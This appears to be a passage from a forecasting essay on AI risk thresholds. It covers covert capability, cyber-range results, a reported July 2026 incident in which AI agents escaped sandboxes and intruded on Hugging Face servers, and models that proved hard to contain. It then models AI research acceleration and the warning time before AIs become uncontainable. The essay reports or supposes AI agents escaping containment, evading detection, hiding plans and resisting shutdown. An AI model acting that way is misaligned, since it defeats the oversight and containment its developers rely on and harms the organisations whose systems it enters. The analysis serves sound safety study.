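In August 2026 Anthropic published its *Risk Report* (2026), a 186-page assessment of the dangers from its own models. The report makes a layered argument about misalignment. It first claims that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning roughly the skill to do harm without anyone noticing. It also claims that the misalignment Anthropic knows about would do little harm, that severe misalignment running through all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have escaped notice, and that safeguards would probably limit the damage if a model tried to do harm.

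Three METR staff members reviewed that argument in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophic harm had been low in July, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

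An AI system might do no great harm because it is unable to, because it is not inclined to, or because people stop it. A developer can hope that the last two will hold as its models improve, but inability won't, because each new model is meant to be more capable. A risk that is low for lack of ability will therefore stay low only for a time, and nobody knows how long. Anthropic lists two relevant limitations of its own analysis: its models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, and capabilities might change suddenly as models get larger.

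Jurkovic and colleagues did a light review, working only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact what they published, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions. Examples missing from the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose. Anthropic also raised its own rating for hazards such as a model tampering with an organisation's systems from "very low" to "low", citing recent security incidents that involved its models, according to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026).

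Some evidence suggests that stealth has barely improved since then. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the testing company Irregular, compared that model with GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the July attack. Average success rose from 85 to 100 percent at finding and exploiting software flaws, and from 94 to 100 percent at simulated attacks on networks. On evading detection, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51 percent and GPT-6 Astra 52. A score near 50 percent is not reassuring, and evading security software is a different skill from deceiving a team of suspicious engineers. But if a lack of stealth keeps agents from surviving an investigation, as METR's spring findings suggest, GPT-6 Astra is little closer to surviving one than GPT-5.6 Sol was.

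### Zero Energy

To survive outside its developer's computers, a model would need a foothold on someone else's. The strongest evidence that current models could get one comes from the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests AI models on *cyber ranges*, which are simulated computer networks for practising attacks. In April 2026 the institute reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a range called The Last Ones, which imitates a small, weakly defended company. The institute then built harder ranges.

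The hardest range is Zero Energy, which the AI Security Institute spent five months designing, building and securing with the security firm SpecterOps. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike the institute's earlier ranges, Zero Energy had no weak path deliberately left for a model to find. On 1 December, the institute announced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that both OpenAI models had compromised the network in every completed run without human help.

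*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, with medians of 42.6 hours and $429. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The two successful models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen models do in its ranges before. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

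The test was easier than a real attack. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the models ran with their cyber safeguards switched off, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start.

The missing safeguards matter a great deal for whether a criminal with a ChatGPT subscription could do the same. They matter less for containment, because developers sometimes switch safeguards off inside their own laboratories, as OpenAI did with many of them for the July tests. Because the models had a head start, the results overstate what they could do without one, though 23 successes in 23 completed runs are still strong evidence after some allowance for that.

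The test's biggest limitation is that it had no defenders, since whether an AI can be contained depends partly on the people trying to contain it. A security team might or might not have noticed an intruder and removed it during those 15 hours. In July 2026, Hugging Face announced an intrusion five days after the agents responsible first ran commands on its servers.

A model would also need to do more than break into computers to survive. It would have to get its weights out of the developer's computers, find enough of the specialised hardware that a large model needs, and keep using that hardware after its owners noticed the missing capacity. Zero Energy tested none of these steps. In July the agents got into another company's servers, but their operators were still able to stop them.

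Hacking ability alone, however, is getting close to the level that developers treat as most serious. OpenAI reserves its "Critical" rating for a model that, without human intervention or with only a broad goal to work from, can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra as Critical when it launched the model in November, and the institute said its results supported that rating for both models.

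Irregular's testers were more cautious about GPT-6 Astra. They judged that it could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but did not see it succeed against fully hardened targets. The two verdicts may differ less than they seem, because "hardened" can describe anything from a carefully designed network that nobody is monitoring to a bank with security staff watching every screen.

### Judgments that aged quickly

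In February 2026 the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence by a large group of experts led by Yoshua Bengio, defined loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. The experts judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for this but were improving in relevant areas, such as working autonomously.

That still looks right for surviving outside the developer's computers and for overpowering society, as far as public evidence goes. But it is little help in judging the lower grades. During those same weeks METR was examining agents that could plausibly start a rogue deployment. The evidence on hacking has also changed since the experts published. At that time the AI Security Institute had yet to report any model completing even the weakly defended network, but by December two models had completed the hard one on every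 attempt.

In September, Cotra doubted that any judgment of this kind could hold for long. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that researchers have not yet agreed on how to test whether stronger AI systems would try to weaken human control or take it for themselves. She finds it hard to set a confident limit on the risk even a few months ahead. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training made the models safer or only taught them to pass.

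On 24 November 2026, Axios reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. It also reported that both companies had models that were far more powerful than their public ones and had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that it might slow down or hold back.

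"Hard to contain" would be true of agents that keep slipping out of their sandboxes and get caught each time, which is roughly what happened in July, and also of agents that had nearly beaten a serious investigation. Nobody outside the companies can tell which the employees meant, and people who are frightened by what they have seen may describe it more strongly than an auditor would. But the employees have seen models that no outside assessor has written about. METR's October review covered models from July, and the public tests of December covered models that OpenAI had already released.

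By March 2026, agents running on the models that outsiders have examined could plausibly start a small rogue deployment. Nobody has shown that they could survive a determined investigation, and METR's spring evidence suggested that they could not, although that evidence is now old for this field. No published test has shown a model surviving outside its developer's computers, and nothing suggests that one could overpower society. So AI systems had probably not crossed the uncontainable-action threshold by early December 2026, though this is less certain for models that companies have kept private.

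## When AI research acceleration begins: definitions and measurements

AI research acceleration has no natural start date. AI gave programmers a little help for years before anyone spoke of acceleration. That help improved gradually, so the progress multiplier rose from 1 without any event marking when it passed 1.1 or 1.5.

At first, AI may have barely sped up research. In early 2025, METR ran a trial in which experienced programmers could use AI on a randomly chosen subset of their tasks. They were about 20 percent slower with AI, but believed it had made them about 20 percent faster. METR (2026) reported in February that newer models do speed up such programmers, but by then the trial method had become unreliable, partly because programmers no longer wanted to work without AI.

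Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules on what precautions to take at each level of danger, includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". According to Cotra's summary of the July version in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), the threshold requires that capabilities be improving twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and that the cause plausibly be AI rather than, say, faster growth in computing power.

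A consistent measure of progress is enough to check whether its pace has doubled. Determining whether AI caused the doubling also requires knowing how fast progress would have been without AI, which nobody can observe.

### Four quantities

Companies publish several figures that sound like a progress multiplier but measure something else. Suppose a researcher spends five days studying whether a new way of sorting training data makes models better at arithmetic. She spends three days writing and fixing code, and two deciding what to test and interpreting the results. Then she gets an agent that does the coding ten times faster, while the other work takes as long as before.

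Suppose a researcher's study takes five days, three of them spent coding, and AI then writes all her code ten times faster. The *share of code written by AI* jumps to 100 percent, but this measures little beyond who wrote the code. Her *uplift*, meaning how much more she gets done, is far smaller than the tenfold gain in coding. Coding now takes 0.3 days and the other work still takes two, so the study takes 2.3 days instead of five. Her uplift is 1 / (0.4 + 0.06), or about 2.2, because 60 percent of the work runs 10 times faster and the other 40 percent doesn't change. Even if the coding took no time, she would be only 2.5 times faster.

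The *share of research tasks completed unaided* depends on how the work is divided into tasks. The agent completed a task unaided if coding counts as a separate task, but not if the whole study counts as one task.

The *progress multiplier* is smaller still, because her experiments take as long to run as before, however quickly she sets them up. Some of the improvement in AI models also comes from training them with more computing power, which doesn't depend on how fast she works.

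The figure of 2.2 rests on the assumption that she keeps doing the same kind of study. Now that coding is so fast, she might test twenty ways of sorting the data and use the comparison to answer a question she used to think hard about. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, uses a standard formula from economics that allows for this. If coding and the rest of research are needed in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes, the formula gives the same 2.2. If researchers can partly substitute one for the other, it can give 10 to the power 0.6, or about 4. Two people who agree on every fact about her working week could therefore give estimates of her uplift that differ by a factor of nearly two.

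People also use the word "uplift" for different things. Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist of Redwood Research and one of the investigators of the July attack, separated several of them in April 2026 in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. His preferred measure, *serial labour acceleration*, is the X at which a company would be equally happy to keep AI or to give it up and have all its employees think, talk, read and type X times faster. Having X times as many employees would be worth much less, because ten people rarely finish a job in a tenth of the time.

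An easier question to put to employees is how much longer this week's work would have taken without AI, but their answers tend to be too high. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that removed most of one class of errors at Anthropic, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. Probably nobody would have spent four years on it, and the fixes, though useful, were worth much less to the company than four years of an engineer's time. In its May survey of AI users, METR (2026) therefore asked separately about the *speed* of work and its *value*. The speed gain looks larger when people take on extra tasks just because AI does them quickly.

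### What Anthropic and OpenAI have reported

The share of code written by AI is the easiest of the four to collect, and it has changed the most. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical engineer there added eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic said this figure almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity.

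Kwa tried to convert the eightfold rise in code output into uplift. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, eight times as much code implies an uplift of about 2.8, the square root of 8. This estimate barely changes with the assumptions about how far coding can replace other work, because if coding were hugely faster and extra code were also very valuable, people would have written far more than eight times as much.

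The weak point is the assumption that a line of code from 2026 is worth as much as one from 2024. In METR's trial, programmers wrote perhaps 1.8 times as many lines for the same kind of task with AI, though this estimate is very rough. After correcting for this and for AI helping less with the most important code, Kwa's model gives an uplift of about 2. Some of the new code is also barely useful. For example, Kwa mentions METR colleagues redoing a project's whole statistical method for one check. His central guess was an uplift of about 2.5 from coding agents alone, and more if AI also helped with other work. He noted that others at METR disagreed.

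Anthropic also polled 130 people from its research teams in March 2026. The median respondent claimed to produce about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as with no AI. Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower, and Greenblatt thought it was much lower. He guessed that serial labour acceleration was about 1.55, and believed that the estimates of well-informed Anthropic employees were closer to 1.5 than to 4. In May, METR (2026) criticised the staff survey in an earlier Anthropic report for its small sample, coarse answer options and framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer in that survey as a "no".

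So for Anthropic in the spring and early summer of 2026, serious estimates of uplift ran from about 1.5 to 4.

Figures for work that agents do with little help are newer. In September Anthropic announced that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI R&D work, meaning that Claude does the work under only high-level human supervision (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). The figure was for August, up from 1 percent in March. Even if Anthropic is somewhat generous in what it counts as leading, that is a very steep rise for five months.

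OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, reports that by mid-August the company's agents were putting in 3.1 workdays for every workday of a human researcher. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) calculated that in August, agents that Anthropic staff were directing worked six hours for each hour an employee worked. These ratios show heavy use but don't measure the value of the work, because an hour of an agent's time may be worth much more or much less than an hour of a person's.

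OpenAI's success rates are more informative. *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI's November sequel to the September publication, estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents finished, without human help, 46 percent of the research tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. Success varied widely by task. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex coding for inference, the software that runs a finished model for its users.

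The spread matters because the tasks agents do badly can limit the overall speed of research. A laboratory whose agents monitor training runs well but write poor inference code still has to wait for people to write that code. But an agent that can't finish a task alone may still save a person most of an afternoon, so a 75 percent failure rate doesn't mean agents are no help. More than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours still needed at least one human intervention, according to Fortune (2026).

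People's attention is becoming a bottleneck. Wilmers and colleagues found that even Anthropic's non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. OpenAI expected its overall progress to grow more slowly than its usage figures, because many things can slow AI research.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

All these figures come from companies measuring themselves, and none is a progress multiplier. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) gives an outside estimate of the pace of progress at one company.

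A METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing the data.

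METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI ability into one score. Since October 2025 Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the same data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

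The estimate falls from 1.9 to 1.4 when the calculation includes models from every developer. METR offered two explanations. Anthropic's older models may have been better than their recorded scores, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to such tests less than its rivals do, in which case the rivals' scores are misleading. Which explanation is right matters because 1.4 is a useful gain, while 1.9 is close to Anthropic's own threshold for a dramatic one.

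METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 percent. It was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not explain the acceleration. It thought other causes played a larger role in late 2025.

Converting METR's figure to a progress multiplier requires that 80 percent, because METR compared the current pace with the earlier pace, whereas the multiplier compares the current pace with what people would manage now without AI. If AI accounts for 80 percent of the extra speed, people working without it would now be going about 1.2 times as fast as before, and the multiplier is 2 / 1.2, or about 1.7. The same calculation gives 1.2 at the low end of METR's range and 2.1 at the high end.

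Outsiders can't check the reasoning properly because Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR was free to publish its top-level conclusions and describe the important redactions. METR also noted that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that much of the public evidence comes from tasks with clear answers and may not carry over to messier work.

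Anthropic's own estimates had also been approaching a doubling. In April it said that AI had sped up its progress by well short of a factor of two. Its public report in August described a large speedup from AI that still fell short of a doubling. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the version METR read was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate there was just under 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it allowed that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. One of its leading indicators implied 1.97. METR considered "roughly two" more informative than "less than two".

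METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. When Anthropic filed to go public that autumn, it wrote that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, read the same evidence and concluded that Anthropic had already met that threshold.

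### How much uplift doubles progress

In April 2026 Anthropic estimated that AI help would double its overall progress only when uplift was "roughly an order of magnitude larger" than it then observed. If the observed uplift was the fourfold gain in the staff poll, the threshold would be about 40-fold. Greenblatt put it at about fivefold. A company that measures a fourfold uplift is therefore close to the threshold by Greenblatt's estimate and far from it by Anthropic's.

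He assumes that research speed is labour raised to the power 0.55 times computing power for experiments raised to the power 0.45. If employees work four times as fast with the same computing power, research goes about 2.15 times as fast. In his model, better research is responsible for about two thirds of AI progress. The remaining third comes from training with more computing power and doesn't speed up. Overall progress is therefore about 1.75 times as fast (two thirds of 2.15 plus one third). To double it, research must go 2.5 times as fast, which requires employees to work about 5.3 times as fast.

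Others have produced numbers of the same order.

| Whose estimate | Labour uplift that doubles progress |
|---|---|
| Kwa | About 3.5, counting only the speed of research and leaving out growth in training runs |
| Greenblatt of Redwood Research | About 5.3 |
| AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, as Greenblatt understands its model | About 8 |
| Cotra | 4 to 9 when acceleration starts, perhaps 10 by late 2026 |
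| Anthropic, April 2026 | About 40, if it meant ten times the figure in its poll |

Kwa and Greenblatt use the same formula for research speed, and nearly all the gap between their estimates comes from which quantity each wants to double. Cotra's estimate rises with time because the easiest discoveries are made first. Faster research also uses up easy improvements sooner, so a laboratory needs more and more uplift to keep its new pace.

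The exponents are the least certain part of the calculation. Greenblatt calls 0.7 and 0.3 somewhat plausible alternatives to his preferred labour exponent of 0.55. Progress doubles at an uplift of about 3.7 with an exponent of 0.7, and at about 21 with 0.3. An uplift of 40 would make progress about 2.3 times as fast with 0.3, and more than 5 times as fast with 0.55. Anthropic's figure therefore looks too high with any of the three exponents, at least if "uplift" means serial labour acceleration.

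Greenblatt allowed that the poll may have mostly captured enthusiasm, with Anthropic expecting progress to double when the same enthusiastic answers reached 40. Later evidence also counts against this reading. By the time METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had about doubled, the company's staff were informally reporting an uplift of about 12, according to Cotra. That is three times the March answer, while Anthropic's rule implied ten times. The comparison is loose because informal reports and a poll of 130 people are different kinds of measurement.

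Greenblatt was also partly wrong. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. He seems to have been about right on how much uplift a doubling takes, but to have expected the uplift later than it came.

### Checking against results

If research at the leading laboratories has sped up, better models should be arriving faster. The public record supports this only weakly so far.

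Anthropic adapted an index published by the research group Epoch AI. In September 2024 OpenAI released the first *reasoning models*, which write out long chains of thought before answering. Since then the best score on Epoch's index has risen steadily by about 14 points a year, while earlier models had been gaining 6 points a year. So the rate of progress on the index had already more than doubled once, after a change that people devised when AI contributed very little to research.

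A faster-rising index is thus weak evidence of AI help unless other evidence rules out a new human idea as the cause. The baseline in METR's comparison may also mix a slow period with a fast one, because it starts in March 2024, before reasoning models existed. The standard in Anthropic's policy is twice the *fastest* sustained rate before AI contributed much, which is harder to meet than twice an average.

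Epoch AI examined four measures of capability and found that progress accelerated on three of them when reasoning models arrived. It found no acceleration on the fourth, which it built from a test of unusual machine-learning problems.

Progress among public models can look steady while progress inside the companies accelerates, because the companies hold back their best models. Mowshowitz grants that the released models alone fit a different explanation, that Claude Mythos Preview was a single jump and the rate of progress otherwise stayed the same. Adding Anthropic's recent internal models raised the estimate of its speedup from about 1.7 to about 1.9. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on the public index, a record that was above the earlier trend. GPT-6.2 Astra roughly matched it within days. Two releases in one month are too few to establish a new trend.

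Anthropic has also tested agents on research, and published the results in April 2026. The agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week on it and closed 23 percent of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97 percent, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing.

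However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, so the agents could always tell whether they were making progress. The winning method also did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models. On another of Anthropic's regular tests, making a small training program run faster, Claude's speedup rose from 3-fold in May 2025 to 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4-fold. Agents do extremely well when they can score their own attempts but have more trouble deciding what to attempt, and Anthropic reports that Claude still falls well short of people at choosing goals.

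Models may be catching up with people at choosing the next step in research. Anthropic collected 129 moments from real research sessions in which the researcher had gone off on a detour, showed its models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the person had the better idea. It preferred the model's idea 51 percent of the time for the best model of November 2025, and 64 percent of the time for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Because Anthropic picked moments when the person had chosen badly, a score above 50 percent doesn't show that Claude has better judgment overall.

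Research could have doubled its pace even while people still made most of the big choices. Anthropic argues that most progress in AI is incremental work, such as scaling something up, seeing what breaks and trying again, and that new ideas on the scale of the transformer (the network design behind today's models) come years apart. If so, agents can speed up research a lot while people supply nearly all the original ideas. That speedup has a limit, as the researcher with the arithmetic study found.

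The effect of faster research on AI progress also depends on how much of that progress comes from better algorithms. Greenblatt assumed two thirds, which gives a required uplift of 5.3 for a doubling in his formula. The required uplift falls to about 4.4 if the share is four fifths, and to 3.5, Kwa's figure, if all progress comes from algorithms. It rises to about 7.4 if the share is half.

### 1.1, 2 and 10 times

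By the spring of 2026, AI systems had almost certainly raised the pace of progress at the leading companies to at least 1.1 times what it would have been without them. Greenblatt's cautious guess in April was an uplift of 1.55, which implies a progress multiplier of nearly 1.2 under his formula. The lowest figure in any of METR's analyses is 1.1, and reaching it would require settling every doubtful choice in the direction that lowers the estimate.

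Whether Anthropic had reached a multiplier of 2 by late 2026 is a much closer call. METR's central estimate implies a multiplier of about 1.7 at Anthropic after excluding other causes, and its baseline may make that figure too high. But the figure is an average over a year, and the steep rise in work led by Claude suggests that the pace was increasing, which would put it above the average by October. Anthropic had probably come near a multiplier of 2 by late 2026 and may have passed it. If a single date is needed, October 2026 is reasonable, with an error of several months either way.

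There is no comparable outside estimate for OpenAI or Google. A figure of 2 looks less likely for the industry as a whole, because METR's figure for all developers was 1.4.

The order of events depends on which speedup factor marks the start of acceleration. If that factor is 1.1, acceleration began before AI systems crossed the visible-misbehavior threshold, even using the lenient date of May 2026 for the crossing. If it is 2, acceleration either began some weeks or months after the stricter date of 26 August or had not quite begun by December.

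Nothing suggests that any company had reached 10. In Greenblatt's formula, that would take a labour uplift of around 130, far beyond the thirtyfold range in which he trusts the formula and about ten times what Anthropic's staff were informally reporting. Agents would have to take over most of the choosing and judging that people still do, as well as the coding.

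## The warning time each order leaves

The three thresholds can come in six orders. In three of them, AI systems become uncontainable before anyone recognises misbehavior, so there is no warning time for acceleration to shorten. In the other three, the warning time depends heavily on when acceleration starts.

| Order | Warning window |
|---|---|
| Visible misbehavior, uncontainable action, acceleration | The whole human-pace gap, at ordinary speed |
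| Visible misbehavior, acceleration, uncontainable action | Ordinary speed at first, compressed towards the end |
| Acceleration, visible misbehavior, uncontainable action | Compressed from the first day |
| Uncontainable action before visible misbehavior, with acceleration at any point | None |

People could get no warning even from AIs that aren't brilliant deceivers. Agents at a company with no monitoring software could become very hard to remove while their plans sat in files that nobody opened. If those agents then resisted a shutdown, people would have no response prepared.

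The order alone is a poor basis for estimating how long a window lasts. Suppose acceleration comes before both danger thresholds, as in the third row of the table, and the gap between them is 24 months of progress at human pace. The window is nearly 22 months if AI speeds up progress by a factor of 1.1, but only about ten weeks if the factor is 10.

### Turning progress into calendar time

If the multiplier changes along the way, each short stretch of the gap has to be divided by its own multiplier. The total time is the sum of the results, as with a car journey at varying speeds.

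Let x be capability, measured in months of human-pace progress, and let s(x) be the multiplier when AI has reached x. A short stretch of progress dx takes dx / s(x) of calendar time. The warning window W is the sum of these from the visible-misbehavior threshold, x₁, to the uncontainable-action threshold, x₂:

W = ∫ dx / s(x), from x₁ to x₂

Nobody has measured the real gap, so the 24 months in these four cases are only an illustration.

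| Multiplier | Calculation | Window |
|---|---|---|
| 1 throughout | 24 / 1 | 24 months |
| 1 for the first half of the gap, then 5 | 12 + 12 / 5 | 14.4 months |
| 10 throughout | 24 / 10 | 2.4 months |
| Starts at 1 and doubles with every 6 months of progress | (6 / ln 2) × (1 − 1/16) | About 8.1 months |

The steadily doubling multiplier is the most dangerous of these because the early part feels ordinary. The first six months of progress take 4.3 calendar months, the next six take 2.2, the next six take 1.1, and the last six take about 16 days. At the halfway point, six and a half months have passed and seven weeks remain. Anyone who assumed the second half would take as long as the first would overestimate the remaining time by almost five months.

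When the multiplier is high, the window depends much more on when the acceleration happens than on the multiplier's exact value. If the multiplier jumps from 1 to 10 after *a* months of progress across the 24-month gap, the window is *a* + (24 − *a*) / 10 months. A jump halfway through leaves 13.2 months. A jump to 100 at the same point would leave 12.1 months, about a month less. For large multipliers, the window is roughly the time AI spends crossing the gap before the acceleration.

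The multiplier in the formula should be that of the developer whose system would become uncontainable first, and it should cover the skills that make a system hard to stop. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) separate "narrow" capabilities, such as optimising AI research benchmarks, from the "broad" ones that most economically valuable work requires, and they show that the narrow ones could accelerate alone. Hacking seems like a skill agents could improve quickly, since an attack either works or doesn't. Hiding from suspicious engineers probably depends more on broad judgment. If agents stay containable because they lack stealth, the window could be longer than the multiplier for AI research suggests.

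### Whether progress would keep accelerating by itself

So far the multiplier has been an assumption. The theory of a software intelligence explosion is an attempt to work out how the multiplier would behave once AI systems did all of the research. In this theory, the growing AI workforce speeds up progress while diminishing returns slow it down.

Economists measure the *returns to research effort* with a number, r, which is how many times AI software doubles in quality each time the total research effort so far doubles. Software quality doubles when an improvement is as useful as being able to run twice as many AI researchers on the same computers. Progress accelerates by itself if r is above 1, continues at a constant growth rate if r is exactly 1, and gradually slows if r is below 1.

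A toy model from Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) shows why the tipping point is there. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same computers can run two researchers. If the next doubling needs six papers, the two researchers take three months to write them. If the one after that needs 18, four researchers take four and a half months, so progress slows even though the workforce doubles each time.

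Now suppose each doubling needs only 1.5 times as many papers as the one before. The doublings take 2 months, then 1.5, then about 1.1, and they keep shrinking so that infinitely many would fit into eight months. Real progress would eventually hit some physical limit, but it might go a very long way first. The dividing line between the two cases is where each doubling needs exactly twice as many papers as the last.

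Past growth of the human population is an example of r above 1. According to *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), the world's population took about 1,100 years to double from 200 million, but only 40 to double from 3.2 billion. More people could farm more land and also think of better ways to farm it.

Davidson and his co-authors put the chance that software improvements alone would keep AI progress accelerating at about 50 percent, leaving aside regulation and other human obstacles. They are more confident about two other feedback loops, in which AI designs better chips (about 65 percent) or AI and robots build more of them (about 80 percent). But these loops are slower, since new chip designs take many months to reach production and new factories take years, according to Forethought's *How Suddenly will AI Accelerate the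 Pace of AI progress?* (2025). If the warning time were already only a few months, new chip factories would do little to shorten it.

### From r to a tenfold pace

Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research, and calculate what they would mean. They write the growth of software quality, A, as

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here E is research labour, λ measures how much extra labour helps, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. After full automation, better software means proportionally more AI labour on the same computers, so E grows in proportion to A. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ−β), so it rises with A if λ is larger than β, or equivalently if r = λ/β is above 1.

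Averaging the estimates gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. Each doubling of software quality then makes growth about 1.31 times as fast, so the next doubling takes 76 percent as long. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, roughly today's pace, nine doublings take 17 months, and by then progress is more than ten times as fast as now. The same method gives about two and a half years at the low end of the range (r = 1.2) and about nine months at the high end (r = 1.9).

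The calculation assumes that r stays constant and that nothing else slows progress. Both assumptions are doubtful, and so are the estimates of r. Two of the three 90 percent intervals extend below 1, in one case to 0.38. The data also come from years when developers' computing power grew very quickly. Some of the progress that researchers credit to better software may have needed the extra hardware, in which case r would be lower once computing power stopped growing. The estimates could also be too low, because most of them leave out improvements that developers make after the main training run.

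The estimates come from Ho and Whitfill (2025), *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, which also includes a calculation with a much less explosive result. If computing power for experiments accounts for about two thirds of what goes into research, extra AI labour can raise only the remaining third, which cuts r by a factor of about three, to below 1. Ho and Whitfill suggest testing this by experiment, for instance by giving researchers computing budgets of randomly chosen sizes.

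The main dispute about a software explosion is how much labour can substitute for computing power. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this with data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. Chan and colleagues read the evidence as showing that a software explosion is not possible if useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Nobody knows whether they do. Small experiments already predict some results of large ones, and AI researchers might get better at such predictions, but an idea that works in a small model can still fail in a large one.

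A related test applies today, before full automation. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that AI progress would speed up without any growth in outside inputs, such as staff and computing power, only if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raised the productivity of AI research by at least 15 percent. They roughly estimate that each point has raised it by 9 percent since coding agents launched. So AI progress is probably not accelerating by itself yet, although they think the effect has been getting stronger.

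### The size of the first jump

For a warning window of a year or two, the initial speedup from AI taking over the research can matter more than whether r exceeds 1, which most of the argument is about.

In early 2025, Forethought estimated that AI software was doubling in quality about every six months, so a 24-month gap in software progress is four doublings. It guessed that a huge workforce of AI researchers might cut the doubling time to a month or two. If the first doubling after full automation takes one month, the four doublings take the following times.

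| r | Days for each doubling | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 (progress slows) | 30, 41, 55, 74 | 200 days |
| 1 (steady growth) | 30, 30, 30, 30 | 120 days |
| 3 (progress accelerates) | 30, 19, 12, 8 | 69 days |

Even where progress is fizzling out, the warning window is less than seven months. An explosion with an r of 3 but no initial jump in pace would take nearly 14 months for the same four doublings, leaving about twice as much warning.

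Estimates of the initial jump range from 2 to 20 times, and Forethought calls them very speculative. The increase might also be gradual, since the handover from human to AI researchers could take anywhere from months to decades. In a slow handover, the multiplier in the window formula would rise gradually, leaving much more warning than a sudden handover would.

Limits on computing power would preserve less warning time than one might hope. Tom Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (2025) examines a standard economic formula in which labour can only partly make up for scarce computing power. With one seemingly plausible setting, even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress only about 30 times. Even at that limit, AI could cross a 24-month gap in about 24 days.

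### Progress in steps

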